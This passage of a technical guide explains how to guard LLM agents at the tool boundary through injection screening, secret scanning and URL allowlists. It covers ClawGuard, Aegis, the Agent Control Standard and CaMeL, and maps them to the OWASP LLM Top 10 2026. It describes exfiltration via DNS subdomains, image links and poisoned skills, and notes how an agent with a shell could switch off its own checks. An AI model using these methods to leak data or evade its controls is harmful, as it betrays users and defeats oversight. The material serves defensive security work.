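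The operator can handle such searches with a URL template for each approved supplier. The host and path stay fixed, the model supplies only a part number and a quantity, and code checks the format of both before building the URL. An injection could still misuse the quantity field to send a few digits, but they would go to a supplier the company already deals with. For suppliers without a template, the assistant can give the link as plain text to the employee, who decides whether to open it.

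## How are the three controls combined, and where should they run?

An operator can run all three controls on every tool call, so that an attack has to get past each of them. This helps more if the controls fail for different reasons and if the agent cannot act without passing through them.

### One call through the whole layer

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to compare three approved suppliers of a machine part. The model proposes a fetch call for the first supplier's price page, and the layer handles it in this order:

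1. Extract and decode the strings in the call, and scan them for credentials and personal data. An ordinary price-page address contains neither.
2. Compare the host name with the allowlist.
3. Look up the host's IP addresses, refuse the call if any of them is internal, and connect to one of the checked addresses.
4. Download the page. If the server returns a redirect, repeat steps 1 to 3 for the new address.
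5. Convert the page to text, redact any recognisable credentials, and run the injection detector on the text that will go to the model.
6. Add the text to the context if it passes, and log the decision.

The scan and the allowlist check come before the DNS lookup because the lookup can leak data by sending the host name to the domain owner's name server. An attacker's injected instruction could put a stolen key in a subdomain of their own domain, and they would receive it even if the tool never connected. If step 1 redacts part of the call, the later steps should check the redacted version, since that is what the tool will run.

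### When one control fails

Suppose the page contains a hidden instruction to find an API key in the mailbox and send it to the attacker's server. If the detector misses the instruction, the model searches the mailbox. The layer also scans the search result and, if the key has a known format, redacts it before the model can read it, so the model has no key to send.

If the incoming scan misses a key in an unexpected format and the model proposes a fetch call with that key in the address, the outgoing scan will probably miss it too, because it uses the same patterns. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports a miss of this kind in an open-source tool that screens what agents write to and read from long-term memory. The tool missed a GitHub token with 37 characters after its prefix because its pattern required exactly 36. In the purchasing assistant, the allowlist would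 still block the request to the attacker's server.

If the attacker can collect data at an approved host, such as one that also serves public forms, the allowlist lets the call through and only the scanner can stop it. A key in an unusual format that the scanner misses then gets past the whole layer.

An attacker chooses the wording, the encoding and the destination together, and can look for a combination that passes every check. The three controls therefore may not fail independently, and multiplying their miss rates can understate the risk. If each control missed one attack in ten, the product would be one in 1,000, but more attacks than that could get through.

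Once the detector has missed an injection, some kinds of harm have no second line of defence among the three controls:

| What happens | Why the other two controls miss it |
|---|---|
| A page makes the agent recommend a bad supplier | The agent only writes an answer and makes no unusual call |
| The agent deletes emails or cancels an order | The call contains no secret and no web address |
| The agent tells one supplier a rival's price | The price matches no pattern and the recipient is approved |
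| The agent spells out a secret through its choice of approved pages | Each address is permitted and contains no secret |
| A script in a downloaded skill uploads a file | The upload is not a tool call, so neither control inspects it |

The operator can prevent some of these by limiting the tools. A mailbox tool without a delete function can't delete anything, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. Whether the checks can stop the uploading script depends on where they run.

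### Four places to run the checks

| Place | What it can inspect | What can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The user's request, earlier steps, and the full text of calls and results | Scripts that open their own connections, and tools that the model's provider runs on its servers |
| A gateway for MCP traffic | The definitions, calls and results of MCP tools | Built-in tools such as a shell, and requests that an MCP server makes itself |
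| A network proxy | The host and port of each connection | Local file access, provider-run tools, and direct connections if no firewall blocks them |
| The operating-system sandbox | The files a program opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes | Anything that happens on another machine |

Checks in the agent's code have the most context. They can compare a call with what the employee asked for, which checks elsewhere usually can't do, and they can read the text before HTTPS encrypts it. But they run on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with a shell tool might edit the configuration that turns them on, or start a program that never calls them.

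A gateway is a separate server that relays MCP messages. One gateway can cover agents from several vendors, and it is a good place to check tool descriptions when a server registers them. The gateway doesn't receive the user's request unless the agent forwards it. Some MCP servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the agent without using the network, so the gateway covers them only if the operator configures the agent to start them through it.

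A proxy or firewall works even when the agent's software doesn't apply the company's policy. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*, a brief from a cloud-firewall vendor, describes an agent that has never loaded the policy and tries to contact an unlisted MCP server. The firewall has no rule permitting the connection, so it blocks and logs the attempt. But the firewall can't distinguish a price enquiry from a stolen quote sent to the same supplier, because HTTPS hides the content of both.

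A sandbox can keep sensitive files out of reach. If the container that runs a skill's script doesn't hold the user's credentials, the script can't upload them. However, a sandbox can't stop the agent from deleting messages in a remote mailbox through a permitted request.

Redaction, injection screening and rules about the task belong in the agent's code or the gateway, where the text is readable. The proxy should repeat the destination check, and the sandbox should limit files and programs. Tools that run on the provider's servers need their own settings, because their traffic does not pass through the operator's machines.

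### ClawGuard

ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, combines several of these checks at the point where the agent issues a call. They built it for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

Before the agent uses any tool, ClawGuard has the model derive rules from the user's request. The rules list the web addresses, file paths and commands the task needs and those it should not touch. The user can edit them before they take effect. Because the model writes the rules before it reads any outside content, a poisoned page can't influence them. An operator who copies the design should also keep third-party tool descriptions out of this step.

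A second set of rules comes from the operator and applies to every task. For example, it forbids reading stored credentials or changing the agent's own configuration. The task's rules can't override it.

For each call, ClawGuard first replaces recognised secrets with labels such as "AWS access key redacted". It then extracts the command, file path and destination, and compares each with the rules:

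- An item on a deny list gets "deny", even if it is also on an allow list.
- An item only on an allow list gets "allow".
- Anything else is "unclear".

In ClawGuard, the strictest verdict decides the whole call, so a call with an allowed destination and an unclear file path is unclear. ClawGuard also treats commands that appear encoded or deliberately fragmented as unclear. The agent waits while ClawGuard asks the user about an unclear call, and ClawGuard blocks the call if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. ClawGuard also redacts secrets in the tool's result.

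In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user wants three blog posts summarized and the summary saved to a reports folder. The third post contains an instruction to send an outside server the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The resulting command contains only the name of the key file, so redaction finds nothing. ClawGuard still blocks the command because the task's rules forbid shell commands and, separately, the operator's rules forbid access to the folder that holds the key.

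ClawGuard checks skills separately, using an LLM to read each one and accept or reject it before its first use. It repeats the check only if the skill's content changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models. The table shows the average share of attacks that failed:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is hidden | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Web and local content | 98.14% | 100% |
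| InjecAgent | Web and local content | 98.75% | 99.78% |
| ChatInject | Web and local content | 96.70% | 100% |
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | MCP tool descriptions | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools and their responses | 75.86% | 94.21% |

The models already resisted nearly all the injections in web and local content, so ClawGuard could add little there. It helped much more against poisoned skills and MCP tools, where the harmful instruction looks like part of how the tool works. On those three benchmarks, its average rate of stopping attacks was 10.57 percentage points higher than that of Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each action serves the user's request. None of the attacks was adapted to ClawGuard, and its rules depend on the model that writes them. In another test, with suspicious skills from a public marketplace, the weakest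 model with ClawGuard stopped only 67% of data-theft attempts, up from 41% without it.

Some skill attacks got past ClawGuard because they needed no suspicious tool call. One was an instruction to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them, and another was an instruction to favour natural remedies when editing a health document. Zhao and colleagues write that the same six cases succeeded against every model, although their results include no successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

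The agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on ordinary tasks when ClawGuard refused every unclear tool call, and 95.1% when a user could approve up to three per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the original without approvals. The purchasing assistant would probably have the same problem, because a request to find new suppliers doesn't include the sites it will need. ClawGuard also refused every unclear call in the security tests, so those results correspond to the 87.4% figure.

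### Aegis

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall that developers can add to an existing agent with two lines of code. Those lines modify the libraries through which the agent talks to its model. Whenever the model outputs a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate program, which works in three stages:

1. It extracts every string from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If there is more than it can extract, it marks the call as suspicious.
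2. It compares the strings with 22 patterns for known attacks and sensitive data, such as database injection, credential files and API keys.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an ordinary "or" condition. This result is weak evidence of how well it would block new attacks, because Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 from known techniques of the kinds that Aegis's patterns cover, and only two were data-exfiltration attacks.

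Aegis checks only outgoing tool calls. Injected text in a tool result still reaches the model, and Aegis can react only if the model then proposes a harmful call. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis can't stop calls made outside the modified libraries. An operator would have to add screening for tool results and a network control for everything else.

### The Agent Control Standard

ClawGuard and Aegis each needed their own way to intercept calls between the agent and its tools. The Agent Control Standard, launched in May 2026 by a group that the security company Zenity helps coordinate, aims to standardize that connection. In September, OWASP announced that the standard's owners had donated it to the community behind the Top 10 list.

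A draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks, which are points where an agent pauses for a decision from a separate program, the "Guardian Agent". The Guardian Agent can respond with allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. All three controls fit into two of the required hooks. The hook before a tool call can scan outgoing data and validate URLs, and the hook after it can screen the result. A third required hook, before the agent's answer reaches the user, could remove images and links that would leak data.

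The standard specifies how to request a decision but leaves the decision to the Guardian, so two products can both follow it and differ greatly in how many attacks they stop. Support may also be incomplete at first. An early roadmap for the Agent Control Standard scheduled "deny" and "modify" for MCP traffic for its third major version, and without them a Guardian could only observe those messages.

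### Designs that don't depend on recognising an attack

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses one LLM to plan the agent's actions from the trusted request and another to process untrusted data. Zhao and colleagues describe this as keeping injected content from influencing the agent's control decisions. In the purchasing assistant, the plan might be to open three price pages, extract the price from each and write a table. A supplier's page could still give a false price, but it could not add a mailbox search to the plan.

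A plan alone doesn't make the data in it safe. If the task includes sending an email to an address found on a page, an attacker can still supply the address. So designs of this kind also track where each value came from, and rules can forbid a tool from using a value from an untrusted source.

CaMeL makes agents less flexible. Zhao and colleagues consider it incompatible with open-ended agents, which choose their next call only after reading the last result. A plan can include opening every search result, but it can't account for an unexpected notice that a supplier has moved its prices to another site.

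In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower mechanism for agents that use MCP. They start from an attack that hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an email signature. A text scanner finds nothing suspicious in the email because the instruction becomes readable only when one of the agent's tools decodes the image.

Their layer treats all decoded content as untrusted, whatever it says. It works as follows:

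1. When a decoding tool returns text, the layer labels it "untrusted", signs the label with a secret key and records it in a ledger that the agent can't edit.
2. The label spreads to anything a later tool produces from that text, and the layer marks the whole session as having received untrusted content.
3. When the agent proposes a critical call, such as sending an email or exporting records, the layer traces the call's inputs through the ledger. It blocks the call if any input or the session itself is untrusted.

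A compromised agent can't get around this by attaching a genuine "trusted" label from other data, because the layer relies on its own record of the session. The signature matters when the label is sent to another system that doesn't have that record.

In one test, all 24 hidden instructions caused a leak without a defence, 62.5% did with a keyword scanner, and none did with provenance binding. Simple tracking without signatures also stopped all 24, but failed when a compromised agent forwarded a forged label to another system. The test used only one logo and one very small model. These limits matter less than usual because the block doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

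The guarantee holds only if the layer handles every critical call and every message between agents, the key stays secret, and the operator registers every tool that can decode hidden content. In the tests, an attack through an unregistered decoder succeeded. The mechanism protects only actions, so a hidden instruction can still distort the summary the user reads.

It also blocks some legitimate work. One of three ordinary tasks failed because it required paying an invoice whose number the agent had read from an image. Yocam and colleagues solved this by letting an authorised person or policy mark that one value as trusted, with an entry in the log.

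Applying the same rule to ordinary web pages would be much more restrictive. The purchasing assistant's fetch tool both brings in untrusted text and sends data out, so it would count as critical. Once the assistant had opened one supplier's page, the layer would block the next. An operator could exempt fixed addresses on approved sites, which would leave an injection fewer ways to misuse the tool.

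### When a check doesn't answer

A check that crashes or times out can either let the call through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Failing closed is the safer default for the whole layer, as it is for injection screening. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project that shares the abbreviation ACS, includes fail-closed handling for errors in a policy, its evidence or its verdict.

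The drawback is that one faulty scanner can stop every agent in the company. Simple local rules can serve as a backup for low-risk calls, such as reading a fixed page from an approved supplier, while emails and payments wait. If the injection detector is unavailable, the layer should still hold back any unscreened result.

Software can also fail open without an error. If an update changes a library that Aegis modifies, calls might stop reaching the firewall while the agent appears to work normally. To detect this, the operator can have the agent make a harmless test call during startup that the firewall must block. If the call succeeds, startup should stop.

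### Delay

Rules add very little delay. Agent Memory Guard took a median of 59 microseconds, and Aegis took 8.3 milliseconds on a local deployment, including the round trip to its decision program. Over 20 tool calls, Aegis would add about 0.17 seconds. Yocam and colleagues report that provenance checks stay under 0.1 milliseconds for calls with at most a few dozen linked inputs.

An LLM judge that takes two seconds per result would add 40 seconds to the same 20 calls if it checked every result instead of only the doubtful ones. ClawGuard's rule-writing and checks increased its agents' token use by about 5%.

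### Secrets in logs and at outside services

A layer that inspects every call also collects the data it is meant to protect. Aegis records blocked arguments in its audit trail, so when it blocks a call for containing an API key, a copy of the key may remain there. Each record also contains a hash that depends on the previous record, which reveals tampering but means that deleting the key later would break the chain. ClawGuard avoids much of this problem by logging calls after redaction, although any secret its patterns miss will still end up in the log.

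The log can store a hash of the original call instead of its text, as one optional part of the Agent Control Standard requires. An investigator can then use the hash to confirm whether a particular call took place. A plain hash doesn't protect a short value such as a PIN, because anyone with the log can hash every possible PIN and compare. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents that.

Sending calls to an outside scanning company raises the same issue on a larger scale. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, the documentation for a very similar standard called AOS, gives examples of the messages a Guardian receives, which contain bank account numbers, the user's email address, and the agent's instructions and reasoning. If a company sends all this to a vendor, the data can also leak from the vendor.

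The operator can reduce exposure by removing credentials and personal data locally before anything leaves the company. An injection detector can usually classify text without seeing the real account numbers in it. URL validation needs no outside service.

### Users who approve without reading

ClawGuard and Aegis rely on a person to decide cases that rules can't settle. Neither team tested what happens when that person approves an attack by mistake.

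If an assistant asks for approval three times per task and one task in 1,000 contains an attack that triggers a request, the user sees about 3,000 requests for each dangerous one. After hundreds of harmless requests, many people will stop reading carefully and click "approve" from habit.

The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. An employee who confirms a short list of suppliers at the start doesn't need to approve each page later, though they may not notice if the list is too broad. The system should block calls that are never acceptable, such as sending a password to an unknown site, without asking.

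When the layer asks a person for approval, ordinary code should write the request, because the model's explanation may repeat the attacker's story, for instance that a supplier needs the key for a "compliance check". A useful request would state that the agent is trying to send text from the employee's mailbox to an address that first appeared on a supplier's web page. For a large payment, the layer can send the request to a colleague in finance, who sees fewer such requests and is not waiting for the task to finish.

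## Which risks on the OWASP list does the layer cover?

The layer's coverage of each OWASP risk depends on how much of that risk passes through the tool boundary. The layer helps most against stolen data and unsafe web addresses, and does almost nothing about corrupted models or an agent that is simply wrong.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition is the third, after those of 2023 and 2025. OWASP based the earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement, and this time it also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project then built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

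The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of incidents could not outweigh it.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP can't simply have averaged the two rankings. Injection ranked eleventh at best by incidents, so with weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for incidents, its best possible score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. Either injection had a very large lead in the vote, or OWASP also used its own judgement.

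### Why injection has so few recorded incidents

The authors attribute the low count to a "defense effect". They argue, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that companies defend heavily against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if few attackers had tried. It also fits poorly with the tests in which adaptive attackers beat every detector. A shortage of persistent attackers may therefore explain part of the low count.

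How people record incidents probably matters too. Vulnerability databases usually list flaws in named products, while susceptibility to injection is a general weakness of models. The attack on Salesforce's Agentforce started with an injection and ended with a data leak, so a classifier that gives each incident one label might count it only as a leak. Victims may also never notice a successful injection. All of these are reasons to keep injection high on the list, but only the authors' explanation implies that current defences work well. Figures on how many injections companies block would help test that explanation.

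Misinformation, by contrast, moved up from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters put it near the bottom. A count of incidents doesn't show what each one cost, so it doesn't establish the claim in Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The choice of sources may also have raised misinformation's rank, since a database of AI harms is likely to include wrong answers that a vulnerability database would leave out.

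### The ten entries and their numbers

The 2023 column gives the nearest equivalent, because OWASP renamed several entries.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 | The system exposes confidential data |
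| LLM03 | Excessive agency | LLM06 | LLM08 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| LLM04 | Supply chain | LLM03 | LLM05 | A model, dataset or software package from outside is malicious or faulty |
| LLM05 | Data and model poisoning | LLM04 | LLM03 | Someone corrupts the model or the data it learns from or retrieves |
| LLM06 | Unbounded consumption | LLM10 | LLM04 | Requests use up too much computing power or money |
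| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 | People or software act on a credible but wrong answer |
| LLM08 | Hidden context exposure | LLM07 | none | Outsiders obtain text meant only for the model |
| LLM09 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM08 | none | Attackers exploit the search system that finds text for the model |
| LLM10 | Improper output handling | LLM05 | LLM02 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

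Excessive agency was LLM08 in 2023 and LLM06 in 2025, and is now LLM03. LLM06 has meant a different risk in every edition, so a control that a company once filed under "LLM06" could now appear to address unbounded consumption.

Some recent sources still use the numbers from the 2023 edition. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a guide that also promotes the company's 2026 threat report, explains version 1.1 of that edition and suggests mapping it to risk registers. Yocam and colleagues' 2026 paper on provenance binding also uses the 2023 numbers. Coverage of the new edition can also be wrong about where a risk belongs. ReversingLabs lists terminal codes and automatically fetched links as additions to vector and embedding weaknesses, but they belong to improper output handling. A mapping should therefore give the edition year and name of every entry.

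A lower rank also doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the category. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, attributes the drop to developers already knowing how to fix the problem. The risk may deserve more attention than its rank suggests for an agent whose answers can contain images and links.

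### What the layer covers

In the table, "substantial" means the layer checks the main route and can stop most ordinary cases. "Partial" means it checks only some routes or attackers often get past it. The ratings are inferences from how the controls work and how they performed in tests, not OWASP's own ratings.

| 2026 entry | Control that helps | Cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Injection screening; the other two limit the damage | Partial | Attacks adapted to the detector |
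| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Data scanning and URL validation | Substantial for credentials in known formats, partial for other data | Paraphrased secrets, and leaks outside tool calls |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | URL validation | Partial | Harmful use of permitted tools |
| LLM04 Supply chain | Injection screening, if it includes tool descriptions | Absent, except for poisoned descriptions | Malicious models, packages and scripts |
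| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | Injection screening | Absent, except for instructions in retrieved text | Corrupted training data and false facts |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | None of the three | Absent | Needs limits on calls, tokens and spending |
| LLM07 Misinformation | None | Absent | Wrong answers that contain nothing suspicious |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | Data scanning | Partial | Hidden text in the agent's answer to the user |
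| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Injection screening | Partial | Searches that cross the boundary between customers |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | URL validation | Substantial for web addresses, absent for other output | Generated web pages, database queries and commands |

The LLM10 rating for web addresses assumes that the layer also checks links and images in the agent's answers. A validator that covers only the fetch tool would miss the image-based leaks found in Agentforce and Superhuman.

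### Injection, disclosure and agency

Injection screening is the most obvious match for LLM01 (prompt injection), but OWASP's advice relies on it very little. According to HackerDNA, OWASP admits at the start of its guidance on preventing injection that no reliable method exists. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP instead recommends restricting what the model may do and what its output can reach. URL validation and data scanning fit this advice better than injection screening does. OWASP also cites Willison's lethal trifecta as a check to make before deployment.

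The 2026 entry for prompt injection also covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that an agent saves to its long-term memory. A text detector misses instructions hidden in media unless something converts the media to text. The layer can screen text both when the agent saves it to memory and when the agent reads it back, since a later version of the detector may recognise what an earlier one missed.

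Data scanning covers tool-call arguments, one of several channels that HackerDNA lists under sensitive information disclosure. Data can also leak through answers, logs, records of the model's reasoning, and the timing of a response. A scanner that checks only outgoing tool calls would have missed OWASP's example from November 2023, which involved no tool. In that case, prompts that repeated a token made GPT-3.5 Turbo output more than 10,000 distinct passages memorised from its training data, at a cost of about $200.

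The layer can also miss more ordinary leaks. Suppose someone mistakenly adds a folder of salary records to the purchasing assistant's document search. An employee who asks about staffing costs might then see a colleague's pay. A scanner on tool results could recognise the names and figures, but it would need the company's access rules to know that this employee isn't allowed to read them.

OWASP identifies three causes of excessive agency:

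- excessive functionality, such as a document reader that can also delete files
- excessive permissions, such as a read-only feature that uses an account with the right to change data
- excessive autonomy, such as an irreversible action that needs no human approval

URL validation mainly reduces the first, because it limits which URLs a fetch tool can reach. It doesn't change the permissions of the account behind a tool. OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions. An operator has to set these limits before the agent makes any call.

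The 2025 edition also recommended complete mediation, which means checking every request against a security policy. A layer at the tool boundary does part of this checking, but OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* tells developers to put authorisation in the downstream system. For the purchasing assistant, that means the mail server itself should block message deletion, even if a call bypasses the layer.

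Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees that agents should have less agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. This is a stronger argument against removing tools than against checking addresses, because an agent that repairs software rarely needs to contact a cloud metadata service.

### Web addresses and improper output handling

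Invicti reports that LLM10 in the 2026 edition now explicitly covers programs that display a model's answer and automatically fetch outside resources named in it, which can send data out. The image leaks worked this way, so removing unapproved images and links from answers directly addresses a risk on the OWASP list.

Placing SSRF under LLM10:2026 is an inference from older OWASP text. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* named SSRF as one possible result of passing unchecked model output to other software, but Invicti and HackerDNA don't mention it in their accounts of the 2026 entry. The inference is reasonable because a URL that the model writes and a tool fetches is still unchecked output.

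SSRF also belongs under excessive agency when the fetch tool can reach more than its task requires. HackerDNA takes this view in an exercise description, arguing that the right fix is to restrict the tool's permissions rather than add a filter. An exact allowlist fits both views of SSRF because it checks the address and defines what the tool may reach, whereas a list of blocked IP ranges is only a filter.

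The rest of LLM10 has little to do with web addresses. Model output can run as code if software inserts it into a web page, a database query or a shell command. The 2026 edition adds terminals and code editors that interpret ANSI escape sequences, hidden codes that control how a terminal displays text.

For example, a supplier could put a script in its company name. If the purchasing assistant copies the name into a table on the buyer's intranet, the script might run in the browser of every employee who opens the page. If the call that saves the table contains no secrets and goes to an approved address, data scanning and URL validation would let it through. The intranet software should encode the name so that browsers display it as text.

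### Hidden context and document search

Hidden context is everything the program gives the model but doesn't show the user, including the developer's instructions, tool definitions and policy text. OWASP broadened the 2025 entry, "System Prompt Leakage", because other hidden text can also help an attacker. For example, tool definitions reveal which calls an attacker could try to trigger through an injection.

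SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover hidden context. They should keep credentials out of it and never make it the only control on what a user may do. A credential scanner can check the developer's instructions and tool definitions before launch, and at run time it can search outgoing calls for passages copied from them. But a user can ask the agent for its instructions, and the answer is not a tool call. Even if the layer checks answers, a paraphrase will often get through.

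Vector and embedding weaknesses affect systems that search by meaning. A program converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embedding in a database. When a user asks a question, the program finds the documents with the most similar numbers and adds them to the model's context. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives an attacker another way to deliver an injection. The layer can screen the retrieved text the way it screens a web page.

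However, many attacks of this type exploit the search itself, and HackerDNA notes that they can work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. Suppose purchasing departments at several companies use the same service, which stores their documents in one database. If the service searches all the documents and only then removes the ones the user may not see, the number of results or the response time can reveal that another company has a document on some subject. The forbidden text never appears in a tool result, so the layer has nothing to screen. The service has to apply each customer's access rules before or during the search.

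Ordinary login flaws can make this worse. OWASP cites one in Milvus, a vector database, and one in RAGFlow, a tool for building RAG systems. Both have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

### Supply chain, poisoning and misinformation

The layer mostly does not cover these three risks. One exception is that screening tool descriptions can catch a poisoned MCP server, which is a supply-chain attack. But a malicious model file can run code as soon as a program loads it, before the agent makes any call.

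OWASP also describes "slopsquatting", which exploits coding assistants that invent plausible names for software packages. An attacker registers one of these names and publishes malicious code under it. When an assistant later tries to install the package, the command contains no secret, and the download comes from a well-known package site that is probably on the allowlist. All three controls can work correctly and still let the malicious package in. A company can prevent this by allowing installation only of packages it has reviewed.

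Poisoning can happen during training, fine-tuning or retrieval. In the first two cases, the harmful behaviour is in the model itself and may stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears. The layer might still block a resulting harmful call, but the model remains corrupted until someone retrains or replaces it. In retrieval, a detector can find a planted instruction but will usually miss a planted falsehood, such as an inflated safety rating in a fake product sheet, because the document looks like any other product sheet.

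The layer cannot detect misinformation, since none of the three controls checks whether a statement is true. If the purchasing assistant mistakes a price per hundred parts for a price per part, it may recommend the wrong supplier, and every call it makes will look normal. Invicti describes a coding assistant that reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. OWASP recommends basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

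Screening can even add to this risk, because dropping or rewriting a supplier's page can make the comparison less accurate.

### Unbounded consumption

None of the three controls limits cost, but the layer is a convenient place to add a limit because it already intercepts every call and can count them.

A limit on the number of tool calls alone is a poor limit on spending, because the cost of a call varies. An agent's context grows with every result, and the model normally reprocesses all of it at each step. If each of 20 tool results adds 10,000 tokens, the model processes 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2.1 million tokens of results over the task. With 40 results the total is 8.2 million, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the tokens. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the cost, but it doesn't remove the problem.

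Invicti reports that the 2026 entry recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps and "circuit breakers" that stop a runaway agent. In ReversingLabs' article, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security also recommends time limits, limits on how many operations run at once, and budgets for each user and session.

URL validation has a small role here. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's advice on LLM06 includes a sandbox that restricts the model's access to networks and internal services. The stated purpose is to prevent exfiltration, so the sandbox doesn't solve the problem of cost.

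An attacker who controls a web page can also make the layer use a lot of computing power by making the page very long, if a detector splits the page into hundreds of pieces or an LLM rewrites it. The layer should therefore cut long results to a fixed size before the detector and the model read them.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. The 2026 LLM edition is the first to define the boundary between the two lists. The LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts by calling tools, keeping memory between sessions and causing effects in other systems.

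Mend.io suggests choosing the list by asking whether the component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The purchasing assistant calls tools, so the agentic list applies to it, as it does to anything with a tool boundary. The LLM list also applies, because the assistant contains a model that can leak data or give wrong answers. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own.

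The agentic list numbers its entries from ASI01 to ASI10. The ratings below are again inferences.

| Entry | What the three controls contribute | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Screening can catch instructions that would redirect the agent | Partial |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Scanning and URL validation block some harmful calls | Partial |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Scanning can stop credentials from leaking, but doesn't reduce an account's permissions | Partial |
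| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Screening can catch poisoned tool descriptions | Partial |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | None of the three confines running code, which needs a sandbox | Absent |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Screening can check text before the agent stores or reuses it | Partial |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Screening can read messages that pass through the layer, but can't prove who sent them | Partial |
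| ASI08 Cascading failures | None of the three stops one agent's mistake from spreading to others | Absent |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | None of the three stops a person from trusting a persuasive agent too much | Absent |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Scanning and URL validation limit where a misbehaving agent can send data | Partial |

The layer covers more of the agentic supply chain risk than of LLM04:2026 because the agentic entry focuses on the tools, servers and other agents that an agent connects to while it runs, and more of that risk passes through the tool boundary.

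### What an auditor can learn from a mapping

A mapping can show an auditor that the operator has considered each risk, chosen a control for it and recorded what remains uncovered. It also helps people who use different standards find the same control. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to specific versions of nine frameworks.

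However, CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework. A company can't pass or fail the Top 10, and an auditor can't tell from a claim to be "OWASP compliant" which tests the company has passed.

Two companies can have the same entry in a mapping but very different protection. Suppose both write "LLM01:2026: detector on tool results", but one uses Prompt Guard 2 and the other uses PIGuard. The mapping would not show that, in Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard stopped more adaptive attacks but also prevented far more ordinary work.

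Counting the covered entries is also misleading, because one incident can involve several of them. The Agentforce attack began with an injection (LLM01:2026), disclosed customers' email addresses (LLM02:2026) and used an automatically fetched image (LLM10:2026). One working check on image addresses would have stopped the leak, and the operator could have listed that check under all three risks. But if the check had an expired domain on its allowlist, as Salesforce's did, it would have failed for all three at once.

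Evidence also goes out of date. Maccherone argues that security teams can review ordinary software as a fixed object, whereas an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs. This is a good reason to repeat injection tests whenever the model, detector or tools change. The argument applies less to a URL validator, which developers can retest against a fixed set of cases after each update.

An auditor should therefore ask for the test behind each claim. For LLM10:2026, the purchasing assistant's operator could show that the layer removes images from unlisted hosts before an answer appears. The record would include the software version, the date, the test message and a test server's log showing that no request arrived. It should also list any routes the test left out, such as link previews in the company's messaging app.
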